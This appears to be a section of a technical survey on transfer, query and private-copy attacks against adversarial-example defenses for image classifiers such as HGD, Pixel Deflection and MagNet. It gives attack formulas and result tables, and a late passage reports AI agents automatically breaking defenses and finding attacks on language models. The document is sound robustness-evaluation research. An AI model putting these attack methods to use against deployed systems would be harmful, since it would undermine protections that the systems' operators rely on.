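Here $m$ is the surrogate. The division puts every gradient on the same scale, and $\mu$ sets how much earlier gradients count. The attack worked best with $\mu$ around 1, the value that gives all gradients equal weight. Suppose the scaled slopes for one pixel value in three successive steps are 2, 1 and −1. Iterative FGSM would lower that value in the third step, but the momentum attack would raise it a third time, because the three slopes add up to 2.

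Momentum raised the success rate against Inception v4 to 48.8% and kept it at 100% against Inception v3. Dong and colleagues also found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum, which fits their explanation. But they mention that the perturbation may instead transfer better because it is larger. Steps in similar directions cancel less, so the final perturbation is larger in Euclidean distance even though no pixel exceeds the budget.

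### An attack network trained in advance

The 2018 competition, CAAD, led to a direct test of HGD. The organizers fixed the perturbation budget at 32/255, twice the 2017 maximum, and cut the time per image from five seconds to one, on a faster processor. Sharma and colleagues had to cut the momentum attack from ten steps to seven to meet the time limit, and it ranked only seventh in a development round.

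They replaced it with an adversarial transformation network, a pre-trained attack network like the one that Preferred Networks had entered in 2017. Its developers adjust its weights until its outputs on many images fool a fixed group of classifiers. All the searching is over before the contest starts, so the time limit hardly matters. Sharma and colleagues took a network trained for budgets up to 16/255 and doubled its perturbations. (This was probably the Preferred Networks one, since Sharma and colleagues say they lacked the resources to train one for targeted attacks.)

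They tried three attacks on HGD's competition entry, using the 1,000 development images from 2017. One-step FGSM run on Inception v3 fooled the entry on 18.6% of the images, the momentum attack run on eight networks fooled it on 69.9%, and the attack network fooled it on all of them.

HGD was at a disadvantage in this test because two of the four classifiers in its entry, without their denoisers, were among the eight networks used to develop both of the stronger attacks. But this overlap can't fully explain the result, because the attack network also fooled NASNet, an undefended classifier outside those eight, on every image.

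The larger perturbation budget probably mattered more. The Tsinghua team had trained the competition denoisers on perturbations of 16/255. At twice that size, according to Sharma and colleagues, the attack network cancels fine textures and draws patterns like jigsaw pieces rather than adding noise, and all the classifiers tested then classified the images as "jigsaw puzzle", whatever the original pictures showed. A denoiser that removes noise while preserving content might well keep such a pattern.

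HGD still gave some protection against the momentum attack, which fooled NASNet on 92.9% of images. The result for the attack network also makes it more likely that the Preferred Networks entry was the source of HGD's unexplained 11.8% in 2017, but we can't be sure because the budget was doubled.

CAAD also scored its defenses more strictly than the 2017 organizers had. An image counted only if the defense classified it correctly against all 48 attackers. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes the winning defense and reports that it scored 50.6%. It put denoising layers inside a network and trained the whole network on adversarial examples made against itself. Under the same rule, HGD's 2017 entry could have scored at most 11.8% against that year's attackers, who had no more than half the perturbation budget.

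### Resizing and shifting the image

Two further methods change the image on which the attacker computes the gradient. The first, input diversity, came from Cihang Xie and several of the colleagues with whom he had designed the randomized resizing defense, and it uses the same operation as an attack. Before most steps, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image, then takes the gradient through that transformation. This favors perturbations that work at several sizes over those that rely on pixels lining up exactly with the surrogate's internal grid. Attackers usually combine input diversity with momentum.

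*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the second method, which was designed to attack defended models. Three of its four authors had worked on HGD. The team mapped which parts of a picture influenced each model's classification, and found that ordinary classifiers relied on similar regions while defended ones, including HGD, relied on different ones. A perturbation fitted closely to an ordinary classifier's regions would therefore miss much of what HGD used.

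Their remedy is to look for a perturbation that works when the picture moves a few pixels in any direction. The attacker maximizes a weighted sum of losses over shifted copies:

$$\max_{x'} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J\big(m(T_{ij}(x')), y\big),$$

where $T_{ij}$ shifts the picture by $i$ pixels one way and $j$ the other, and larger shifts get smaller weights. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction there are 225 copies, which would mean 225 gradients per step. But a classifier responds almost identically to slightly shifted copies of a picture, so the gradient for one copy is roughly the gradient for another, moved over. The attacker can compute a single gradient and average shifted versions of it. This amounts to blurring the gradient with a grid of weights $W$. Combined with FGSM, for example, the attack becomes

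$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x J(m(x), y)\big),$$

where $*$ stands for the blurring. If three neighboring pixels have slopes 3, −1 and 4, FGSM lowers the middle one. With equal weights, blurring gives the middle pixel a slope of 2, so the attacker raises all three. The resulting perturbations are visibly smoother, and this may be a second reason why they get past HGD, which learned to remove the fine-grained noise that ordinary gradient attacks produce.

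Dong and colleagues tested these attacks at 16/255 on HGD's competition entry and seven other defenses. The table shows the share of images each system misclassified when the surrogates were four undefended networks attacked together (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet).

| Attack | HGD | HGD, with blurred gradients | Range for the seven other defenses, with blurred gradients |
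|---|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM | 4.9% | 29.9% | 31.2% to 43.3% |
| Momentum | 38.6% | 73.3% | 68.3% to 77.2% |
| Momentum and input diversity | 57.7% | 82.6% | 78.0% to 84.8% |

HGD was by far the strongest of the eight defenses against plain FGSM, where the next best misclassified 13.4% of images. Against the strongest attack, it ranked in the middle. HGD's lead in 2017 therefore depended heavily on the attacks in use at the time.

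The success rate also depended on the choice of surrogates. The strongest attack fooled HGD on only 38.3% of images with Inception v3 as the sole surrogate, and on 58.7% with Inception-ResNet v2.

This was a black-box attack in that no gradient passed through any of the defenses. But the researchers chose the blur size by trying several on five of the defended systems, including HGD, and measuring how often each attack succeeded. An attacker who couldn't query the defenses couldn't have done that. The advantage was probably small, because success rates rose with blur size and then leveled off, so any fairly large blur would have worked.

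Dong and colleagues concluded that the defenses they had tested were "far from real security". Their group included half of HGD's authors, so this is a notable change from the 2017 description of HGD as very robust against black-box attacks.

### Why averaging helps

Momentum averages gradients over past steps, input diversity over image sizes, and blurring over positions. This may work because averaging aligns the surrogate's gradient more closely with the target's.

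Suppose a surrogate's gradient has two perpendicular parts, one of length 1 that it shares with the target and an unshared one of length 3. If the target's gradient consists only of the shared part, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is $1/\sqrt{1^2+3^2}$, or about 0.32. If the attacker averages nine such gradients, with the same shared part but unrelated unshared parts, the unshared part shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{9}$, to length 1, and the cosine rises to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Without any new information about the target, the attacker now has a perturbation that does more than twice as much damage to it.

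A real target's gradient also has a part that no surrogate shares, and averaging can't recover it. For HGD, that part includes whatever the denoiser adds. This would explain why end-to-end attacks reduced HGD's accuracy to zero with a perturbation budget of 2/255, while much more elaborate transfer attacks did not, even with a budget of 16/255.

### HGD in recent benchmarks

Researchers still test new transfer attacks on HGD. The most thorough recent comparison is *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which ran dozens of attacks under the same conditions: 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255, ten steps for most attacks, and usually a single surrogate, an undefended ResNet-50. The table shows how often some of these attacks fooled HGD and an undefended Inception v3.

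| Attack made on ResNet-50 | Inception v3, undefended | HGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 17.7% | 5.9% | 11.8 points |
| Momentum | 37.4% | 17.9% | 19.5 points |
| Momentum and input diversity | 57.1% | 42.0% | 15.1 points |
| MEF | 91.4% | 86.7% | 4.7 points |
| OPS | 98.7% | 98.1% | 0.6 points |

MEF searches for an image whose whole neighborhood has a high loss, on the theory that a broad region of high loss is more likely than a sharp peak to carry over from one model to another. OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations and accumulates the gradients. HGD did barely better against OPS than a network with no defense.

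Wang and colleagues tested HGD alongside four other defenses. Of the five, HGD made the fewest mistakes against iterative FGSM and the most against OPS. An adversarially trained network misclassified 39.7% of the iterative FGSM images and 60.9% of the OPS images. Even the weakest attacks in the benchmark scored nearly 40% against that network, so it may well misclassify many of these images without any attack. The defenses' ranking against iterative FGSM was a poor predictor of their ranking against OPS.

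HGD can still look strong against older attacks that use a single surrogate. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) lists success rates against HGD of 6.9% for input diversity and 16.9% for translation invariance when the surrogate is Inception v3. The first figure is close to the 9.7% that the 2019 study found with the same surrogate.

Targeted transfer attacks have also remained difficult. *RaPA* (2025) reports that two established attacks built on ResNet-50 made HGD return the chosen label only 0.1% and 0.8% of the time. The paper's own attack, which randomly removes some of the surrogate's weights as it searches, beat the next-best method by 10.5 percentage points, so it succeeded at least 11% of the time. By contrast, Athalye and Carlini's end-to-end attack produced the chosen label every time at 4/255. An attacker without access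 to the denoiser can usually make HGD fail, but has much less control over which wrong answer it gives.

Despite these results, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) credits HGD with "enhanced robustness against both white-box and black-box adversarial attacks", much as the original abstract did. That claim still holds when HGD is compared with an undefended classifier under weak transfer attacks, but not when attackers have full knowledge.

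### Attacks that only ask questions

If the defended system returns probabilities or scores, a query attacker can estimate its gradient from them, preprocessing included. One way is SPSA, the method that Uesato and colleagues used against JPEG compression. For each estimate, the attacker draws $q$ random lists of signs, $v_1, \dots, v_q$, with one +1 or −1 per pixel value, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{\ell(x+\delta v_i) - \ell(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i,$$

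where $\delta$ is a small step and $\ell$ is a loss calculated from the system's answers. Each term takes two queries. The attacker then runs PGD with $\hat g$ in place of the gradient.

Changing all the pixels at once can reveal the slope for each, because the influence of the other pixels enters with a random sign and tends to cancel out in the average. Suppose the loss has slopes 3 and −2 for two pixels. With signs (+1, +1), the fraction is $3-2=1$, so the term is (1, 1). With signs (+1, −1), the fraction is $3+2=5$, so the term is (5, −5). The average of the two terms is (3, −2), the true gradient.

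It cancels slowly in a large image. With 268,203 values and 100 sign lists, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would typically be about $\sqrt{100/268{,}203}$, or 0.02. An unrelated direction typically has a cosine of around 0.002 and is as likely to point the wrong way as the right one. Combining a hundred such estimates would take 20,000 queries and raise the cosine to about 0.19 if the gradient stayed the same throughout.

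When a system returns only a label, an attacker can use a decision-based attack. The attack starts from an image the system already misclassifies and moves it toward the original picture, keeping each change only if the image is still misclassified.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compares attackers with full knowledge, transfer attackers and both kinds of query attacker on 16 models. It uses "white-box" to mean that the attacker has access to the defense and adapts the attack to it. Three of its authors had worked on HGD, but the 16 models include neither HGD nor Pixel Deflection. Uesato and colleagues didn't need SPSA for their HGD experiment because they could compute HGD's exact gradient.

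The effect of query attacks on these two defenses can therefore only be inferred from results on similar ones. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10's small images, at a perturbation size of 8/255, for an undefended network and three defenses from the benchmark. The full-knowledge and transfer columns are for iterative FGSM, and the transfer attack used an adversarially trained network as its surrogate. NATTACK is a query attack that learns a distribution of perturbations instead of estimating a gradient.

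| System | Full knowledge | Transfer | SPSA | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Random noise inside the network | 23.5% | 60.0% | 78.7% | 48.6% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 48.3% | 70.2% | 61.1% | 48.6% |

JPEG compression is the closest of these defenses to HGD, since both apply a fixed transformation to the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. It did reasonably well in the transfer test, but query attacks were slightly more effective against it than a white-box attack, which had to approximate the gradient. HGD should be no harder to attack with queries, because it is deterministic and its output changes smoothly with the input. An attacker who could see its scores and make enough queries could estimate the end-to-end gradient that PGD used to reduce its accuracy to 0%. The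 number of queries needed is unknown, and would presumably be larger if the attacker saw only labels.

### Pixel Deflection

None of the comparisons above, from CAAD to the 2026 benchmark, includes Pixel Deflection. That leaves the original tests by Prakash and colleagues, which were transfer attacks with the undefended classifier as the surrogate. These attacks did not use momentum or any of the later methods.

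The HGD results give some reason to expect that those methods would have worked against Pixel Deflection. HGD also did very well against simple attacks on undefended surrogates, and a Pixel Deflection attacker would start from a better position because they would have the exact weights of the protected ResNet-50. Like PGD, momentum attacks also continue after the first wrong answer, while the iterative FGSM in the original tests stopped there.

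Sharma and colleagues tested one defense that resembles Pixel Deflection. It discards 10% of the pixels at random, fills the gaps by smoothing, resizes and pads the image, and passes it to two classifiers, one of them adversarially trained. Its accuracy against the attack network at 32/255 was 33.3%, the highest of the seven systems, but its accuracy on clean images was only 77.8%, compared with 98.3% for HGD's entry. Pixel Deflection replaces only about 0.1% of the pixels, so it lowers clean accuracy much less and presumably also disturbs an attack less.

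Pixel Deflection may have an advantage against query attacks. It picks new pixels on each run, so the same image can get slightly different scores, and SPSA relies on measuring small differences between scores. In Dong and colleagues' results, the defense with random noise inside the network had 78.7% accuracy against SPSA, well above the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, the two randomized defenses also usually did better than the others against query attacks.

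However, the gain came largely because SPSA works poorly when the answers are noisy. NATTACK reduced the noisy network's accuracy to 48.6%, and an attacker with full knowledge reduced it to 23.5%. An attacker can also send the same image several times and average the scores, so the noise increases the number of queries needed but doesn't block the attack. Pixel Deflection adds much less randomness than that network does, so it would probably gain less.

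### What became of ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) claimed black-box robustness more explicitly for ensemble adversarial training, HGD's main rival that year. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes security against attackers with full knowledge as the ideal, but black-box security as "a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed ML models".

The defense was meant to fix a fault in an earlier method, which trained a network on one-step attacks against itself. Such a network can lower its training loss by becoming robust, or by bending its loss surface near each training image so that one-step attacks point in a useless direction. The paper reports signs of the second. With pixel changes of up to 16/256, a one-step attack using the gradient of an Inception v3 network trained this way fooled that network on 26.6% of images. The same attack worked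 better without the network's weights, fooling it on 36.3% of images when it used the gradient of an ordinary Inception v4 instead.

In ensemble adversarial training, some of the adversarial examples come from other networks with fixed weights. The network in training can't weaken those examples, so it has to learn to classify them. Tramèr and colleagues got their best result with an Inception-ResNet v2. They tested it with 20 transfer attacks made on networks that weren't used in its training, and the worst raised its error rate from 20.2% to only 27.0%.

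They state in the paper that the method doesn't protect against iterative attacks by someone with the weights, and that they hadn't considered attackers who query the system. They add that an attacker who sees the system's confidence scores could estimate its gradient. They also prove a result about future black-box attackers, but only for those whose attacks aren't "much stronger", on average, than the ones used in training.

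The network scored much higher in the 2017 competition while its weights were secret. It led the first development round with 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the weights, and the organizers kept the network as one of their baselines. The best baseline averaged 77.3% in the final, so this network scored at most 77.3%. Better attacks in general may explain some of the drop, but contestants could now also compute the network's gradient directly, and the winning team did.

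This network was still useful as a component. The 24th-placed defense, which had held up well against its worst attack, randomly changed the image before passing it to the network.

Transfer attacks then improved beyond what the theorem covers. The momentum attack, using Inception v3 as its only surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255, fooled the Inception-ResNet v2 trained with ensemble adversarial training on 7.8% of images. Dong and colleagues raised this to 23.3% by attacking six networks at once, two of which had been trained the same way. By 2019, the attack with blurred gradients and input diversity reached 78.0% at the same budget, using only undefended surrogates. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports success rates of 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7% against three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training.

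## Does a break with full knowledge carry over to an attacker without the weights?

Athalye and Carlini attacked HGD and Pixel Deflection with full knowledge of both defenses and reduced accuracy to 0%. In their experience, defenses that an informed attacker can break "also tend to be insecure against black-box attacks". If that pattern holds here, both defenses are probably insecure even when the defender keeps every weight secret.

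If no image within the budget fools a system, a black-box attacker can't find one either. But a system with many adversarial examples might still be safe in practice if nobody could find them without the weights. Athalye and Carlini claim that attackers usually can, citing Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors.

### Training a private copy

Athalye and Carlini's black-box attacker may know which defense is in place and lacks only its exact parameters. Such an attacker can proceed as follows:

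1. Read the paper or the code to learn how the defense works and how the defender trained it.
2. Train a private copy on similar data.
3. Break the copy end to end, with full knowledge of its weights.
4. Submit the resulting images to the real system.

This is a transfer attack whose surrogate includes the same type of defense as the target. The surrogates in the published transfer attacks on HGD had no denoiser. A white-box break shows an attacker without the weights how to carry out the third step. Whether the fourth step works depends on how similarly two separately trained copies respond to the same perturbation.

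Attackers can improve their odds by aiming for a larger margin, the $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), because an image that only just crosses the copy's decision boundary may not cross the real system's. A larger margin requires a larger perturbation.

### The ten detectors

For their first test, Carlini and Wagner split a training set of handwritten digits (MNIST) in half and trained a defended model on each half. They attacked one model with full knowledge of it and tried the altered images on the other. The table shows their MNIST results, with distortion measured as the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

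| How the detector works | What the attacker's copy lacked | Success against the defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier | The defender's half of the data and all the weights | 98%, at a distortion of 5.3 |
| Reads the classifier's inner layers | The defender's half of the data and the detector's weights | 84%, or 98% with 28% more distortion |
| Measures how typical the classifier's last hidden layer looks | 95% of the data | As successful as with full knowledge, at the same distortion |
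| Checks whether the answer changes when parts of the network are randomly switched off | The defender's data and all the weights | 90%, or 98% with 15% more distortion |

As a control for the first result, Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack between two undefended networks. It also succeeded 98% of the time, at a distortion of 5.1. When the attacker had full knowledge, the distortion was 2.26 with the detector and 2.05 without it. Losing access to the weights therefore more than doubled the necessary distortion, with or without the detector. The detector added 10% to the distortion in the white-box case and 4% in the private-copy case.

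However, the attacker without the weights had to change the images more for the breaks to carry over, and Carlini and Wagner set no limit on the size of the change. If distortion had been capped at 4, the attacker with full knowledge would usually have succeeded, while the one with a private copy would often have failed. The extra distortion was even greater on CIFAR-10's color images, where transferable examples needed about four times the distortion of ordinary ones.

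The last detector in the table is random, like Pixel Deflection. To beat it with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner had to find images that worked on many randomly thinned versions of the network. Those images, unchanged, also fooled a separately trained network 90% of the time. They credited the defense with making a white-box attack nearly as hard as a black-box one, and called it the only one of the ten that they hadn't completely broken.

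They reported private-copy results for only five of the ten detectors (the four in the table, and one so similar to the first that they didn't describe its results separately). Two of the others had already failed against an attacker who didn't know about them, so a private copy would have been unnecessary. Another only blurred the image, so it had no trained parameters to hide. The remaining two rely on a standard statistical summary of the image, and they reported white-box breaks for both but no transfer test. The evidence for Athalye and Carlini's "tend to" is therefore good but narrow, since it covers only five detectors and small images.

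### MagNet's secret parameters

MagNet is more similar to HGD, and Meng and Chen explicitly claimed that it is secure against an attacker who knows everything about the defense except its parameters. MagNet uses autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. One, the reformer, replaces each image with a reconstruction before classification. Others act as detectors and reject images that they reconstruct badly.

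Meng and Chen conceded the white-box case. When they ran C&W through the reformer, every image fooled it. They considered that kind of attacker very hard to stop and took their inspiration from cryptography, where everyone may know how a cipher works as long as the key is secret. A defender would train many autoencoders and pick one at random for each session, or even for each image. To make the autoencoders differ, they trained them together with the loss

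$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{MSE}\big(x, a_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{MSE}\big(a_i(x), \bar a(x)\big),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the output of autoencoder $i$, $\bar a(x)$ is the average output, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The first sum penalizes bad reconstructions. The second rewards each autoencoder for disagreeing with the average, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the reward.

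They tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders. Adversarial images made against one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about 0% when the system used that autoencoder, but accuracy was above 90% when it used any other. When the system chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was about 81%, which matches a seven-in-eight chance of roughly 92.5% accuracy. By this reasoning, adding more autoencoders would bring accuracy closer to 92.5%.

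The attacker in this test was weak, though. It prepared for only one of the eight autoencoders and used a margin of zero, so its images lay just past the boundary. Meng and Chen had removed the detectors because the original C&W attack could handle only one network. They avoided high-margin images because they thought these would be unfair to a system without detectors. They acknowledged in *MagNet* that their good results might be due to attacks that weren't powerful enough.

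Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked many copies at once. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and looked for a single image that would fool all of theirs:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \max\Big(\max_{k\neq t} Z_k(R_j(x')) - Z_t(R_j(x')),\, -\kappa\Big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\, 0\big).$$

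Here $R_j$ is one of the attacker's reformers, $Z_k$ is the classifier's raw score for class $k$, and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The middle term falls until the score for $t$ exceeds all others by the margin $\kappa$ after every reformer. $D_j$ is a detector's output and $\tau_j$ is its alarm threshold, so the last term reaches zero once no detector raises an alarm. The constants $c$ and $d$ balance the three terms.

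Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 1. They also made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so an image that passed theirs would probably pass the defender's too. On 1,000 test images with randomly chosen target labels, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

The average distortion was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an attack on the undefended classifier. These increases of 37% and 50% are much smaller than the doubling in the first detector experiment, probably because the attacker has the exact classifier under Meng and Chen's threat model, so only the autoencoders were secret.

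The comparison with cryptography holds only if an attacker can do no better than try every key, as Meng and Chen themselves stated, and their defense didn't meet that condition. Knowing 32 wrong keys to a good cipher doesn't help anyone guess the right one, but autoencoders trained for the same job on similar images evidently have enough in common that an image that fools 32 of them usually fools another.

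Carlini and Wagner trained the defender's autoencoders as well as the attacker's, so the experiment didn't target Meng and Chen's own trained system. They had to write the CIFAR-10 version from the paper's description because the published code didn't include it. They don't mention whether they used the loss that rewards disagreement, which might have made transfer somewhat harder. They advised anyone claiming security against this kind of attacker to test with a copy of the defense as the surrogate, since such an attacker can do better than using an unsecured model.

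### HGD and Pixel Deflection

Nobody appears to have published a private-copy attack on HGD. Its published results do rule out the simplest version of Athalye and Carlini's claim, that a defense with 0% accuracy in a white-box test is useless against every other attacker. In Liao and colleagues' black-box test at 16/255, HGD scored 72.2% and ensemble adversarial training scored 62.0%. A defender who expected only attacks of that kind would have been right to choose HGD. The end-to-end result doesn't show this, because a defense that stops simple transfer attacks can score the same 0% as one that stops nothing.

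But HGD's good scores in that test and in the NIPS 2017 competition came against attackers who hadn't read about it and had no denoiser in their surrogates. The contestants could hardly have trained a copy, because the HGD paper came out about two months after their final entries were due.

Attacking through a private copy of HGD would probably work much better. Like MagNet's reformer, HGD's denoiser is a trained network in front of a classifier that the attacker may be able to download. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial images made through one cleaning defense usually fooled other types of cleaning defense, and a copy would be a closer match. HGD's denoisers also seem to learn similar corrections when trained with different classifiers, since a denoiser trained with one classifier also protected another. However, the MagNet break used images of 28 by 28 and 32 by 32 pixels,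 and we don't know how much extra perturbation an attacker using a copy of HGD would need on full-size photographs.

The answer is clearer for Pixel Deflection, because the defense has no trained weights of its own. Apart from the classifier, a defender can hide only a few settings and the random draws. Someone who has read the paper and downloaded the same ResNet-50 can run the whole defense. Athalye and Carlini's white-box attack didn't depend on knowing the draws, since its targeted images had to produce the chosen label on at least nine of ten runs. So their break applies almost unchanged to an attacker who knows only the method, as long as the classifier is public. If it is secret, the attacker needs a surrogate for it, and the result is harder to predict.

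### Do the two kinds of test rank defenses alike?

Even if breaks don't carry over exactly, a white-box test might show which of two defenses will do better against black-box attackers. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) examined this by running 14 black-box attacks at 4/255 on nine defended ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench. This public leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standardized test for attackers with full knowledge.

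The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against seven of the models. The momentum attack used an undefended surrogate. Square is a query attack that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that help the attack.

| Model | Training | AutoAttack | Momentum transfer | Square (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 50.5% | 1.3% | 20.6% |
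| ResNet-50 | Standard adversarial training | 43.8% | 1.7% | 16.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Standard adversarial training | 42.9% | 1.3% | 15.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Adversarial training with heavy data augmentation | 28.0% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial training with heavy data augmentation | 27.1% | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial training with heavy data augmentation | 26.0% | 0.6% | 8.7% |
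| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial training with heavy data augmentation | 26.0% | 0.5% | 8.6% |

Before rounding, the seven models rank in the same order under Square as under AutoAttack, although the last four are too close together for their order to mean much. Under the momentum attack, the second training method is still better than the first, but the order within each group is different. ResNet-18, the weakest model under AutoAttack, resisted the momentum attack slightly better than the two larger models with the same training. White-box results thus predicted the success of query attacks better than that of transfer attacks, perhaps because a query attack, like a white-box attack, searches the defended system itself.

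The model in second place on the leaderboard was a large exception. It combines a robust network with an ordinary undefended one, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 58.5%. Yet seven of the 14 black-box attacks worked better on it than on models with plain adversarial training, whose accuracy under AutoAttack is between 25% and 38%. All seven rely on surrogates. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the undefended network made the model vulnerable, because the attackers' surrogates were also undefended and resembled it.

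All nine models in this study have substantial white-box robustness. The study therefore supports the view that defenses that do well against informed attackers also tend to do well against less informed ones, which hardly needed evidence. It can't show how well a defense with 0% white-box accuracy, like HGD, holds up against an attacker without the weights.

The experiments with different surrogates bear more directly on the private-copy route. Swin-L withstood almost all adversarial images made on undefended networks. BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates and adjusts how much each counts based on the target's outputs, succeeded against it only 1.3% of the time. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES robust surrogates, including a smaller Swin network that the same developers had trained in the same way, its success rate rose to 12.6%, almost half of AutoAttack's rate with full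 knowledge. Robust surrogates lowered success against an undefended target by an average of 35 percentage points, so the improvement on Swin-L came from matching the surrogates to the target.

Fenaux and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, though the effect was smaller than on CIFAR-10. Their best attack with an undefended surrogate raised the error rate of defended models by 3.7 points, and their best with a defended surrogate raised it by 8.2 points. They also made adversarial examples on ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least robust to the most, and found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred, so an attacker apparently doesn't need an especially good surrogate.

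These success rates are far below the 99% and 100% against MagNet. A private copy helps the attacker only where the target has the same weaknesses, and adversarial training leaves fewer of them within the budget. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025), which included robust targets in its comparison, also reports that existing attacks of this kind fail to generalize to more challenging scenarios. The route is therefore most dangerous to defenses with little or no white-box robustness, because the copy has many weaknesses and the attacker needs only one that the target shares.

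### What a copy costs

Training HGD takes modest resources. Liao and colleagues made their 210,000 training images from public photographs with public networks, and trained on six GPUs in batches of 60 for 20 to 30 passes. That is at most about 105,000 training steps, which a university laboratory could manage. The attacker doesn't need to train anything, though, because the team published its code and weights. Secrecy could protect only a defender who had trained a new denoiser and kept it private.

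Data may be a larger obstacle where the defender's images are private, as with medical scans, but the attacker may not need much of it. Carlini and Wagner's attacker did as well with only 5% of the training data as with full knowledge against the detector that measures how typical an image's hidden-layer values are.

Missing code slows attackers down but doesn't stop them. Seven of the ten detectors had no released code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it, so they rebuilt those seven from the papers. One detector proved very difficult to train, which suggests that an attacker who rebuilds a defense can still fail to train it.

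Published code isn't always usable, either. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers that described defenses for images and linked to code. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the defenses from only 46. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions. They stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong. An attacker with a single target could also spend longer on it.

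A defender could even hide whether there is a defense. Fenaux and colleagues estimated how much this helps by modeling the attack as a game in which the defender chooses a defended or undefended model and the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate. They compared the outcomes when both choose in secret and when the attacker knows the defender's choice. Knowing the choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, knowing the defender's choice gave no gain on CIFAR-10 and a gain of 0.18 points on ImageNet.

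Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. Their results support this, but the effect is tiny. In this last version of the game, the defender's best strategy is to always use a defended model on CIFAR-10 and to use one about 88% of the time on ImageNet, so an attacker can assume there is a defense. The game doesn't measure the value of hiding which defense is used or its weights.

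AI agents can now do part of the attacker's work. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of agents broke 37% of 51 real implementations of image defenses and 87% of 24 simplified ones written as exercises. A defense counted as broken if the attack cut accuracy to less than half its value on clean images. The best single model named, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79%. In a version from a few months earlier, the best agent broke 21% of the real implementations, and the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. The agents always had access to the defense's code, so these results cover breaking a copy of the defense, not transferring the attack to the original. They probably understate what agents can do today, because agents have improved greatly since mid-2025. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since discovered attack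 algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing methods, though against language models instead of image classifiers.

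## Does a white-box break count against a black-box claim?

A white-box break could show that a black-box claim is false, or that it is true but hardly worth making. Athalye and Carlini mostly argued the second. They quoted a footnote where Liao and colleagues conceded that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious, and replied that security against oblivious attacks is "not useful". Whether they are right depends on who attacks image classifiers and what those attackers know.

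### Attackers who don't know about the defense

Athalye and Carlini reason that any serious attacker will suspect a defense and look for a way around it. They add that many earlier defenses already stopped oblivious attackers, who don't know a defense is there, so one more isn't much of an advance. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) go further and see no justification for studying the oblivious attacker at all. Carlini and Wagner had defined that attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against such a weak one. According to the guide, they regret not saying so explicitly and discourage researchers from citing their paper in support of the threat model.

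A 2018 conference talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* required every threat model, at a minimum, to allow for an attacker who knows the published method and expects to face it. This is a modest assumption for HGD and Pixel Deflection, because their code was public.

An imperfect defense can still be worth having against less serious attackers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) praise a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to cope with spammers who misspelled telltale words. The filter made mistakes in the worst case, but the trick was common at the time, so stopping it made practical sense. Companies also use malware classifiers that they expect a motivated attacker to fool, because the classifiers still catch unsophisticated attackers.

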